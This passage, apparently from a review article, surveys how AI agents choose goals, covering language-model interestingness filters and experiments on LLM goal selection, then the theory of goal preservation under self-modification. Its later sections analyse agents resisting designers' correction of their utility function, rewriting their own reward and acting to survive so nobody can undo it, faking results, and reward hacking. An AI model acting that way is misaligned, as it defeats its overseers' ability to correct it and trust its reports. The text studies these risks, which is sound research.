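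The other main limit is that an agent can rank only the goals it can represent. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish first-order problems, in which all goals come from one goal space, from second-order problems, in which new goal spaces also keep appearing. Little-Zoo is first-order because its designers fixed the objects and instructions. Learning to use a spectrometer is closer to second-order because the robot previously could not represent a goal such as "no trace of copper in the solvent".

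Most methods in Colas and colleagues' survey take their goals from a predefined set or from outcomes the agent has already experienced. The IMAGINE algorithm creates new goals by recombining parts of sentences that describe known ones, but it still starts from language that people taught it. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes a set-up in which Google's Gemini model proposes tasks for an agent in virtual worlds and directs its practice towards weaker skills. This supplies more goals, but a low score alone is not enough to tell whether the agent is about to learn a skill or cannot learn it.

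People can also supply goals as the agent develops. Sigaud and colleagues call an agent teachable if others can influence the goals it generates, and suggest that this makes open-ended learning easier because the agent does not have to discover every new kind of goal alone. The chemists could tell the robot about copper contamination on the day the spectrometer arrived, but only if they had already thought of it.

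## Using language models to judge which goals are worthwhile

Learning progress doesn't show that detecting contamination is more worthwhile than stacking beakers, and the chemists don't have time to rate every goal the robot might set itself. But people have written a great deal about what they find interesting, useful or dull, and language models learn from that writing. Some researchers therefore propose using a language model to judge which goals are worthwhile.

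Depending on the design, the model may have to generate goals, predict which of them people would prefer, or judge which are worth pursuing. A model can be good at one of these tasks and bad at another. It might correctly predict that chemists would rather develop a new method for the spectrometer than clean the balance, even if cleaning the balance would improve their measurements more. It might also compare any two goals well but never think of testing the solvents for copper.

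### Filtering out boring tasks

The proposal to use language models to judge which goals are worthwhile goes back to *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023), short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness". Earlier researchers tried to define interest with formulas for novelty or diversity, but agents tended to satisfy the formulas with trivial variations. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

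OMNI replaces the formula with a language model:

1. The program gives each task a weight that rises with the agent's learning progress on it.
2. It sends the language model a description of the environment, a list of tasks the agent already does well, and the tasks to assess. The prompt explains that the agent should learn as many interestingly different skills as possible.
3. The language model predicts which tasks people would find interesting, and the program multiplies the weights of the boring ones by 0.001.
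4. The program divides each weight by the total to get the probability of practising that task.

Suppose the model labels two of the laboratory robot's four tasks boring:

| Task | Learning progress | Probability without the filter | Probability with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour 50 ml of water | 0.20 | 33% | 67% |
| Detect copper in a solvent | 0.10 | 17% | 33% |
| Stack 11 beakers | 0.15 | 25% | 0.05% |
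| Stack 12 beakers | 0.15 | 25% | 0.05% |

The filter can only lower a task's weight, so an interesting task still gets no practice if the robot has made no measurable progress on it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They labeled 15 tasks from the game as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks, which were numerical repeats such as collecting seven pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent could never complete. They used GPT-3 to filter the tasks. The table gives medians over ten runs, and a task counts as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

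| Method of choosing tasks | Interesting and boring tasks learned (of 105) | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly at random | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| Learning progress with the filter | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Although the agents with the filter hardly practised the boring tasks, they also learned more of them, presumably because the skills overlap. In BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks, the same three methods learned 1, 4 and 8 tasks.

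Agents trained with the language model's labels did about as well as agents trained with the researchers' own labels. That is impressive for GPT-3, but the boring tasks were easy to spot. In Crafter they were repeats, and in two further experiments they were combinations or rewordings of interesting tasks. A model can recognise all of these without being able to judge whether pouring matters more than detecting copper.

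In a third environment, a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. Agents learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when the program added random tasks and selected among them by learning progress, and none when it sampled tasks uniformly. Most of the random tasks were too difficult, so the result is better evidence of GPT-4's ability to generate feasible goals than of its ability to judge which goals are interesting.

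### Writing new tasks as code

Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, gave the language model more to do. It writes the simulated world in which a task takes place as well as the task:

1. An archive starts with three tasks, such as crossing a bridge with gaps.
2. The program picks an archived task at random and retrieves the tasks most similar to it, including ones that agents failed to learn. A language model reads these and proposes a new task that should be interesting and neither too easy nor too hard.
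3. A language model writes code for the world, the reward and a test of success. If the code does not run, the model gets the error messages and tries again, up to five times.
4. Another prompt compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. If it is not interestingly different, the program discards it.
5. An agent trains on the task, starting from what an earlier agent learned on a similar one.
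6. If the agent succeeds, the task joins the archive. If it fails, the language model modifies the task and the agent tries again. After a limited number of attempts, the program archives the task as a failure.

This design handles the admission question by generating a few candidates instead of searching the whole goal space. It also avoids comparing a new task with the whole archive, because it uses the similarity of the tasks' descriptions and code to choose which old tasks to include in the model's input. This relevance rule takes little compute, but it will miss any connection between tasks whose descriptions and code look different.

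In one run with training, agents learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the filter discarded 1. The failures influenced later tasks. After an agent failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later tasks involved crossing platforms but not pushing anything across them. When Faldor and colleagues removed either the archive or the requests for interesting tasks, the system produced less varied tasks and fewer that were both learnable and counted as interesting.

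A language model judged what was interesting in that last comparison, which gave the full system an advantage because its tasks had already passed a similar check. The measure of variety avoids this problem, but a varied set of tasks may still contain nothing worth doing. Fifty people who looked at the agents' attempts agreed with the automatic test of success 72.7% of the time, so some archived "successes" were probably failures, and later tasks may have built on them. The longest run, with 200 iterations, involved no training and relied on the assumption that agents would learn every task.

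Language models have improved greatly since these experiments, and developers now use them to choose goals in scientific discovery systems as well as simulated worlds. These uses assume that a model's choices resemble those of the people who wrote its training text.

### Choosing potions

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with an alchemy game from cognitive science. It compared 175 people with 50 runs each of five models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments.

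The goals are six potions. To brew one, a player must select two or four ingredients in the right order. The player then sees whether the flask fills. Some recipes contain clues to others. After 12 practice trials with assigned potions, the player completes six blocks of 24 trials and freely chooses a potion each time. In a surprise test, the player then has to give every recipe four times, along with the recipes for two new potions that can be inferred from the others. Players receive no extra pay or course credit for learning the recipes.

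Molinaro and colleagues measured the diversity of a player's goals by entropy, where *pᵢ* is the share of free choices that went to potion *i*:

*H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ*

This is 0 for a player who always chooses the same potion, and about 1.79 for one who chooses all six equally often. The table shows averages.

| Player | Goal diversity | Chose the same potion as last time | Correct in free trials | Correct in test | Correct on new potions |
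|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% | 10% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% | 4% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe that worked and kept brewing that potion, so it was right most of the time while it could choose. In the test, it did little better than the 17% expected of a player who knows one recipe out of six. Claude mostly chose whichever potion came first in the list, and mostly got it wrong. Centaur switched often without learning much. Gemini came closest to people and learned nearly all the recipes, but its runs varied far less than people did, since some people learned everything and others almost nothing.

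The researchers then asked three of the models to reason step by step before each choice. Gemini's goal diversity rose to 1.70, about the same as people's, and Qwen's rose from 0.20 to 0.73, but GPT-5's fell to 0.04. Test scores improved to 32% for GPT-5 and 38% for Qwen, still far below the human average. Telling models to behave like a university student taking part for course credit helped even less. GPT-5's diversity was 0.08, and Gemini worked through all six potions in a regular cycle about ten times per run, compared with about twice for people.

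In a follow-up, GPT-5.4 played the visual game through a web browser, as people had, to test whether the text format had affected the earlier results. Its goal diversity was 0.30, it repeated its previous goal 84% of the time, and it scored 27% in the free trials and 18% in the test. It often reused the same ingredients even when they had failed.

### What a small game can show

The models were given a description of a game in which the player creates potions, then asked which potion they would like to create. They were not told to learn all the recipes. GPT-5's strategy is excellent for a player who wants full flasks. Molinaro and colleagues regard it as a sign of "reward hacking", the exploitation of a known solution to earn positive feedback, but that seems too harsh because the models had no stated objective that the strategy could undermine. It is harder to find an interpretation of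 the game under which Claude or GPT-5.4 did well.

OMNI's prompt, by contrast, states the aim of learning many different skills, and its language model advises another agent instead of playing. The potion game measures what models do by default, so it doesn't refute OMNI. None of its variations tested whether one sentence asking for broad learning would have been enough to produce it. Defaults still matter for an agent that sets its own goals, because its designers cannot write an instruction for every choice it will face. The game also lists all six goals, as Oka's prompt listed all ten facts, so it tests how models rank goals, not how they decide which goals to consider.

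A model that differs from people may be making better choices. Molinaro and colleagues also ran a fishing game in which a player fills a net with one kind of animal and loses the contents by switching to another. People tend to stick with a half-full net even when switching would be better. The researchers calculated how much better the alternative had to be before a player was as likely to switch as to stay, on a scale where 0 is optimal. People averaged 3.17 and Gemini 2.49, so a model that matched people exactly would have played worse than Gemini. GPT-5 averaged 4.55 and Centaur −1.68, meaning that Centaur switched too early. Claude abandoned its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each.

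The similarity between runs of one model may be the more serious problem. If 50 chemists each choose what to investigate, some will probably try what the others neglect, whereas 50 robots running the same model might all neglect the same thing.

### Generating goals from nothing

In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) let Qwen3-4B, a small language model, propose its own task, solve it by writing and running code, and save notes in a file for later runs. On its own, the agent wrote a calculator and programs that generate passwords, convert temperatures, and recognise palindromes, leap years and prime numbers. It also wrote several programs that test for square and perfect numbers.

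These are standard programming exercises, common in the text such models learn from, and the agent solved them well. But it explored the surrounding files only if the prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. It also repeated tasks because it had not recorded doing them, or had recorded the answer without the task. Nachkov and colleagues got the most varied tasks when they told it to record each task with the action and outcome, which is roughly what OMNI-EPIC's archive does automatically. When a user asked for more novel tasks, the agent complied only in the next run because it had not saved the advice.

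The study is qualitative, and the behavior of such a small model is weak evidence of what the best models would do. *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides better evidence, at least for research. It had six recent models read the literature of four research areas up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 proposals, then compared these with what researchers in those areas published in 2026. Taken together, the proposals drew on as wide a range of papers as the published work did and covered the same tasks and methods, but they rarely contained the same concrete approaches.

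Experts who reviewed the models' proposals and real papers without knowing which was which gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that no human paper resembled. This is evidence against the possibility that those proposals were good ideas people had missed. The models' proposals fell short of the papers most in how likely they seemed to succeed and least in presentation. A similar proposal for the laboratory robot would be to "look for contaminants in the solvents", which is sensible but doesn't include a workable plan for finding copper.

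### Predicting what experts prefer

Choosing between finished proposals might be easier than writing them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

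Before the discussions, the researchers' preferences agreed with those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

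The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the others ranged down to about 41%. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best result is only just distinguishable from guessing. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% with more time to reason. But Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, so a model can be very capable in other ways without being good at this task.

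Some errors had little to do with the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed the probabilities that models gave by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, though the instructions told them not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did much worse than chance on the 18 pairs that shared a question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. The models failed to ignore irrelevant information, which designers can fix by removing that information if they know what it is.

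In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one reader objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers, who spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models, which reasoned briefly and could not search the web. Another asked about letting the models debate, since discussion had helped the researchers. More time, web search and debate might raise the scores, but they would not show how well the labels identify worthwhile research. A model that predicted the labels perfectly would still be reproducing ten people's opinions about research that nobody has carried out.

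### Judging goals by their results

Transcripts of the researchers' discussions show why opinion is an uncertain guide. Some disagreements came from misreading, but 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which an experiment can't settle the way it can settle a factual question.

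Models can learn to judge better where results are available. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) uses records of agents working on long tasks, and has a model choose the better direction at points where an agent could have gone different ways. What happened later in the record determines the right answer. When a model trained to make these judgements advised another agent on unfamiliar tasks, that agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. Similarly, Anthropic found that AI agents trying to reduce measurable failures in language models, such as deception, devised methods that beat ideas from experienced researchers.

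In both cases somebody had already decided what success was. A definition of success is enough to judge many of the laboratory robot's instrumental goals. For example, the robot can test solvents for copper for a month and check whether its measurements become more accurate. But the benefit may take years to appear, and a record of past results contains nothing about an instrument that arrived yesterday. A language model trained on text about how chemists use spectrometers could suggest the copper test on the first day. It would help much less if the robot developed an ability that nobody had written about.

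Zhang and colleagues expect any model of what is interesting to develop faults once a system optimises against it. If the robot trained its goal generator to produce whatever the language model called interesting, it might learn to describe beaker stacking as "a study of granular stability". They propose to keep correcting the language model with new human judgements. The safety researchers' 53% agreement before discussion suggests that quick ratings would not be enough for difficult choices, and careful ratings take time that the chemists hoped to save.

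## Keeping goals fixed through self-modification

A language model may help the laboratory robot find and rank new goals, but the robot must also decide which existing goals to keep when it rewrites itself. The best-known answer is that final goals need no special protection, because an agent will protect them on its own.

### The argument for goal preservation

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. One is goal preservation. Suppose the robot could install an update that replaces its final goal of accurate measurement with tidy shelves. It predicts that after the update it would tidy the shelves and leave the samples unmeasured. Because it still wants accurate measurements when it makes this judgement, it counts the update as harmful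 and declines it.

The same reasoning applies to almost any final goal. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. People who accept it therefore often expect very capable agents to keep whatever goals they start with.

The argument assumes that the agent knows what its goals are. In his *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), on the website Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro expects self-improving systems to want to clarify their goals too. A machine that wants to play both chess and checkers has to weigh one against the other, and a utility function can record the weights. But clarifying a goal can be hard to distinguish from changing it. Suppose the robot wants accurate measurements and also wants to finish by five. To express this as a utility function, it must decide how many minutes of delay a more accurate reading is worth.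 If its old program didn't determine that number, the robot adds to its goals by choosing one, and it can't decide which to choose by trying to preserve the goals it already had.

### Three ways to value the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument and finds that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

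In their model, the agent takes an action at each time step *t* and then receives a percept, which is whatever it observes next. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and percepts. In most models the policy never changes, but here each action has two parts:

*aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁)*

The first part, *ǎₜ*, is what the agent does in the world, and the second, *πₜ₊₁*, is the policy it will use at the next step. In another version of the model, the agent instead chooses its next utility function, *uₜ₊₁*, and then acts in whatever way best serves it. An agent avoids modifying itself by choosing the policy or utility function it already has. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because a fixed policy can respond differently as the history grows.

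The agent is assumed to be able to modify itself in any way at any time. Real agents are more limited, but if an agent that can modify itself without limit does itself no harm, a less powerful one has fewer opportunities to harm itself.

Each step brings a utility between 0 and 1. A discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so the agent tries to maximise the expected value of:

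*u(step 1) + γ × u(step 2) + γ² × u(step 3) + …*

Everitt and colleagues define three kinds of agent, which differ in the utility function they use to evaluate later steps and in how they expect to behave at those steps.

| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Policy it expects to follow |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either, with the same result |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | The one it has now |
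| Realistic | The one it has now | The one it will have by then |

A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome a 1. The sum is then 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible score. Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess program that submits its moves through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it use the interface to change its utility function to "return 1". After the change, playing well no longer increases its utility. At worst, it acts only to survive so that nobody can change the function back, and it may be hard to stop.

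An ignorant agent expects to follow its present policy whatever it does to itself. It therefore assigns the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, and may choose the harmful one. Designers are likely to build such an agent if they think of it as separate from the world it acts on. For example, a Mars rover built this way might have no reason to avoid driving into a rock that will wreck its computer.

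Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every later policy the agent adopts will choose actions just as good, by the original utility function, as those the first policy would have chosen. Their proof starts from an agent that has acted optimally so far and is choosing its next policy. If a candidate would act worse than the original policy after some percept, adopting it lowers the expected value, because the agent gives every percept a nonzero probability. The original policy is still available and scores higher, so the agent rejects the candidate. Hibbard had proved only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself alone. That result also holds for ignorant agents, and it does not rule out damage from another optimal policy.

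The theorem's guarantee covers the agent's behaviour rather than its code. The robot could still replace its program with a faster one that makes the same choices, or halve every number in its utility function, which changes none of its preferences. The guarantee also covers only the situations the agent actually gets into, so a later policy may act badly in situations that should never arise.

### Two days in the laboratory

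A small example shows why it matters which utility function the robot uses to evaluate the future. Suppose the robot can either measure or rest on each of two days. If it measures, it gets an accurate result with probability 0.8. Its utility function *u* gives 1 to a day with an accurate result and 0 to any other day. On the first morning, as it starts to measure, it can also switch to a function *u′* that gives 1 to every day. With *u′* it has no reason to measure on the second day, so we assume it rests.

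If the robot keeps *u*, it expects 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 on any of the three ways of valuing the future. They disagree about what happens if it switches:

| Robot | Value of keeping *u* | Value of switching to *u′* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 1.6 | 1 + 1 = 2 | Switch |
| Ignorant | 1.6 | 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 1.6 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | Keep |

The hedonistic robot judges both days by *u′*, because it will have that function by the end of each day. The ignorant robot judges them by *u* but wrongly expects to keep measuring.

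Better foresight would correct the ignorant robot but make no difference to the hedonistic one. Even if the hedonistic robot correctly predicts that it will rest on the second day, it gives that day a 1, because *u′* gives every day a 1, and it still switches. The realistic robot makes the same prediction but gives the day a 0. Omohundro's conclusion therefore requires an agent that both foresees how a modification will change its behaviour and judges the result by its present utility function.

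Designers might want the realistic robot, but it brings difficulties of its own, which Everitt and colleagues point out:

- If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, the robot will resist their attempts to correct it.
- If they intended the function to improve as the robot learned more about what people want, the robot may modify itself to stop that learning.
- If they made it try things at random in order to learn about the world, it may remove this habit, because random actions usually lower expected utility.

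The last of these could also affect which goals the robot considers, because MAGELLAN's agent relied on random choices to notice when a goal that had seemed hopeless became learnable. If the robot removed such choices to protect its final goal, it might become worse at finding the instrumental goals that serve that goal.

A fixed utility function also does not guarantee accurate data. The chess program might keep its utility function but alter the chessboard program to report a win. The theorem covers changes to the agent, not to the evidence the agent receives.

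### Agents that are nearly optimal

The realistic agent also has to find the best action every time. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study an ε-optimiser, an agent that chooses actions whose expected discounted value is at most ε below the best available. They prove that, even when ε is small, the loss can grow exponentially if the agent can modify itself.

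Suppose the robot takes one step a day, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01. The most it can expect from any day onwards is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. Somebody offers it an upgrade that will make it stop measuring permanently on day 67. From that day, it will lose the full 10, but on day 1 that loss counts for only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096. This is within its tolerance of 0.01, so it may accept.

In general, a loss of δ at step *t* counts as γᵗ⁻¹ × δ at the first step. Since this can be no greater than ε, the most the agent can lose is:

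*loss at step t ≤ min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))*

For the robot, this limit is 0.01 on day 1, about 0.1 on day 23 and about 1 on day 45, and by day 67 the robot could lose everything. Heavier discounting makes the limit rise faster, so with γ at 0.5 the robot could lose everything by day 9.

Other imperfections do not grow in this way. Tětek and colleagues also considered agents that always choose the action they judge best but have a slightly wrong utility function, slightly wrong beliefs or the wrong discount factor. With the same γ, an error of up to 0.01 in each step's utility reduces total discounted utility by at most 0.2, however many times the agent has rewritten itself. An error of up to 0.01 in its probabilities reduces it by at most about 1.65. Such an agent chooses successors that are optimal by its own nearly correct standards, so it passes on its original error without adding to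 it.

These are limits on the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every ε-optimiser will do so badly. They assume the agent can modify itself without restriction and nobody corrects it. The upgrade would also have to damage the robot's judgement before stopping the measurements. On day 60, the coming loss would count for almost 5, and a robot whose choices were still within 0.01 of the best would undo the upgrade.

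The losses also occur in a future that the agent hardly values. If the chemists cared as little about day 67 as the robot did on day 1, they would have lost almost nothing by their own standards. The result matters when designers care about the distant future and discount it only to keep the robot's calculations manageable. Tětek and colleagues think this is the likely case.

### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

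A more philosophical objection is that an agent might drop its final goal without making a mistake. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) raise it in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* against the claim that almost any rational agent would pursue certain instrumental goals, including preserving its final goals. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality much as they define means-rationality, and Omohundro's argument relies only on means-rationality.

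Suppose the robot measures every sample on Monday and deletes its goal of accurate measurement that night. On Tuesday it measures nothing, but it no longer has that goal. So there seems to be no time when the robot fails to do what its current goals require.

An obvious objection is that the robot acts irrationally on Monday night, when it still wants accurate measurements, knows that deleting the goal will end them, and could get them by keeping the goal. Southan and colleagues answer that means-rationality normally forbids an agent from destroying the means to its goal, but not when the means is the goal itself. In that case, the agent no longer has the goal by the time it fails to achieve it.

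Critics reject the exception because they think an agent is irrational for neglecting a necessary means, not for the failure that follows. This seems right. Someone who intends to sail tomorrow but burns the boat tonight is irrational tonight, whatever they want in the morning.

Much of the disagreement is about what it is to have a goal. If *s₁*, *s₂* and so on are the states of the laboratory on successive days, the robot might be trying to maximise either of these:

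- *U₁(s₁) + U₁(s₂) + U₁(s₃) + …*
- *U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + U₃(s₃) + …*

A robot that uses the first sum, like Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent, applies Monday's utility function to every later day, so on Monday night it counts deleting the goal as a loss. A robot that uses the second sum, like their hedonistic agent, applies each day's own function to that day. It loses nothing by deleting the goal and may gain by switching to an easier one. An agent that considers only the present step also has no reason to protect its goal, because it gives no weight to the later choices that a new goal would spoil.

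Southan and colleagues claim only that means-rationality permits an AI system to abandon its goals. They do not predict that AI systems will do so, and they accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it. If they are right, an agent's rationality does not guarantee that it will keep its goals. There may still be practical reasons to expect agents to keep their goals. Developers want agents that complete long projects, and an agent that dropped its goals whenever it was convenient would be of little use to them.

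### Trusting a successor's proofs

Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows what each modification would do to it. In practice, it would have to find out. It could run tests, but these cover a limited number of cases, and an error in the part of the program that chooses goals could do lasting damage. A stricter approach is for the agent to accept only changes it can prove are safe.

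Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied an agent that works like this:

1. The agent has a fallback for every observation, which might simply be to do nothing.
2. A clever component that the agent does not fully trust, the suggester, may propose another action. It must supply a proof that this action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.
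3. The agent checks the proof. If it is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it uses the fallback.

Suppose an agent departs from its fallback only when it has proved that doing so is at least as good. Anyone who believes the axioms behind the proofs can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. Now suppose the agent wants to install a new version of itself with the same design. It cannot foresee everything the new version will do, so it needs a general argument that the new version will do at least as well as its fallback. The argument is that the new version will depart from its fallback only when it has proved that doing so is at least as good, and that whatever it proves is true.

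The robot can confirm the first premise by reading the new version's code. The second is the difficulty, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let φ be any statement. In plain words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ is true" only if it can already prove φ itself. The proof uses a self-referential statement:

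1. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ".
2. Construct a statement *S* that is equivalent to "if *T* proves *S*, then φ". Kurt Gödel's methods make such statements possible.
3. Within *T*, one can now argue as follows. Suppose *T* proves *S*. Then *T* also proves that it proves *S*, because checking a proof is a mechanical task. Together, these give a proof of φ in *T*, so φ is true by step 1. This argument establishes "if *T* proves *S*, then φ", which is *S*.
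4. So *T* proves *S*, and it also proves that it does. By *S*, it follows that φ.

If *T* could prove that all its own proofs were trustworthy, it could prove any φ, including "0 = 1". A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its own proofs are trustworthy. If the robot and its new version both reason with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the robot cannot prove that whatever the new version proves is true. It then has to reject the upgrade, even if its reasoning would stay the same. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle.

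The obstacle does not rule out every upgrade. If the new version could make only three choices, the robot could check each one directly. But an agent usually wants a more capable successor because the successor will find solutions the agent cannot, and in those cases the agent has to rely on the successor's reasoning.

A reader of the *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* suggested a simpler requirement, that each version show only that the next one will act on safety proofs in the same system and pass on the same restriction. The robot could confirm this by reading its successor's code, but it still wouldn't know that following the rule is safe. The reader also noted that no later version could adopt a better logic.

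### The button that nobody presses

Löb's theorem implies that if the agent gets round the obstacle by assuming that its successors' proofs are true, its system becomes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares describe how the assumption could lead to bad decisions even in an agent that did not use formal logic.

An agent's only goal is that somebody presses a certain button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it can safely wait. This reasoning is equally convincing at every later step, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox.

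Each version of the agent believes the button will get pressed only because it trusts the next version's judgement. However, an agent that reasons with ZFC and does not trust its successor cannot justify waiting, so it presses the button at once. The Löbian obstacle therefore prevents the paradox, and any method of removing the obstacle has to prevent the paradox in another way.

### Partial solutions

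One method uses a series of formal systems. *T₀* is ZFC, *T₁* is ZFC plus axioms stating that whatever *T₀* proves is true, and so on. An agent that reasons with *T₇* can approve a successor that reasons with *T₆*. Löb's theorem does not apply, because no system has to prove its own soundness. But each rewrite moves down one level, so the agent can justify only seven before it reaches *T₀*.

Fallenstein and Soares find another result more promising. There is an infinite series of sound systems in which each proves that the next is correct, but only about a limited class of statements, so the agent never runs out of systems. These statements have the form "for every number *n*, P(*n*) holds", where a computer can check each case. An example is "for every *n*, the AI does not destroy the world up to time *n*". The statement that somebody will eventually press the button does not have this form,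 since no amount of waiting would refute it. An agent using this series therefore cannot rely on its successor's proof that someone will press the button as a reason to put off pressing it.

Many goals fit the required form. If the agent discounts the future, everything after a late enough date can add only a tiny, known amount to the total. The agent can then express "this action is at least as good as the fallback" as a claim about every finite period.

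These results concern agents that reason by formal proof, which is a poor way to predict what happens in a laboratory. Fallenstein and Soares accept this but argue that logic suits the narrower task of reasoning about a program's code. They also mention that a system by Paul Christiano and others, which used probabilities instead of proofs, had almost the same form of the procrastination paradox.

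Researchers call the general question the tiling problem, because each version of the agent should fit the next as one tile fits another. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski explains that a set of properties tiles if, when both an agent and its successor have them, no self-modification will remove them. He regards self-trust as the main obstacle. A LessWrong post, *Working through a small tiling result* (2025), examines a simple program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program cannot prove its own safety, but a small change to its rule restores its self-trust.

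Demski's *Understanding Trust project update* describes his later work with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, his co-authors on the paper *Understanding Trust*. The three proved a tiling theorem for agents that follow updateless decision theory. Such an agent chooses the response to an observation that would have been best to plan for, given what it believed before the observation. They showed that it never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unmodified. The theorem assumes that the agent's initial beliefs are coherent and that it is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical consequence of what it believes. Logical omniscience is a large assumption for a self-modifying agent, because an agent that had it would have little to gain from becoming a better reasoner.

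*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces this assumption with conditions on how the agent learns. If the agent misjudges its own future choices by an amount ε, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε, and the error does not multiply through the argument. As the agent learns, its average error falls towards zero. The proof requires either that the agent keep exploring or further assumptions about how its choices in different situations are related.

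An average that falls to zero still permits occasional large errors, as long as they become rare. That may be good enough for an agent that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times and can recover from each mistake. It is less reassuring for self-modification, where a single mistake could remove the agent's ability to recover.

Current work is also moving from an agent's trust in itself to people's trust in AI. *Abram Demski*, a profile on the website of the research training programme MATS, describes a project with two idealised learners, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other AI progress. Demski wants to know when the human learner should trust the AI learner.

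### Goals about changing goals

In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) doubts that designers can keep a highly capable agent's goals in place by making part of its program unchangeable or by having another AI watch it. The agent might adapt the rest of its program to get around the fixed part, or persuade someone to change it. Goertzel would instead give the agent a metagoal, a goal about how its other goals should change. One kind is meant to keep those goals stable, and another lets them change but limits how fast.

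For stable goals, the metagoal requires each change to be smaller than the last by a fixed factor. If *G(t)* is the agent's set of goals at time *t*, *N* is the interval between comparisons and *d* measures how different two sets of goals are, then:

*d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))*, where *c* is less than 1

The fixed factor is essential because changes that keep shrinking can still add up without limit, as they would if the robot's successive changes had sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With a fixed factor *c*, the total is at most the first change divided by (1 − *c*). If the first change has size 1 and *c* is 0.5, the changes add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. If *c* is 0.99, the robot's goals could still move by 100.

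Goertzel bases his analysis on the contraction mapping theorem. A contraction mapping is a function *F* that brings every two points closer together by at least a fixed factor:

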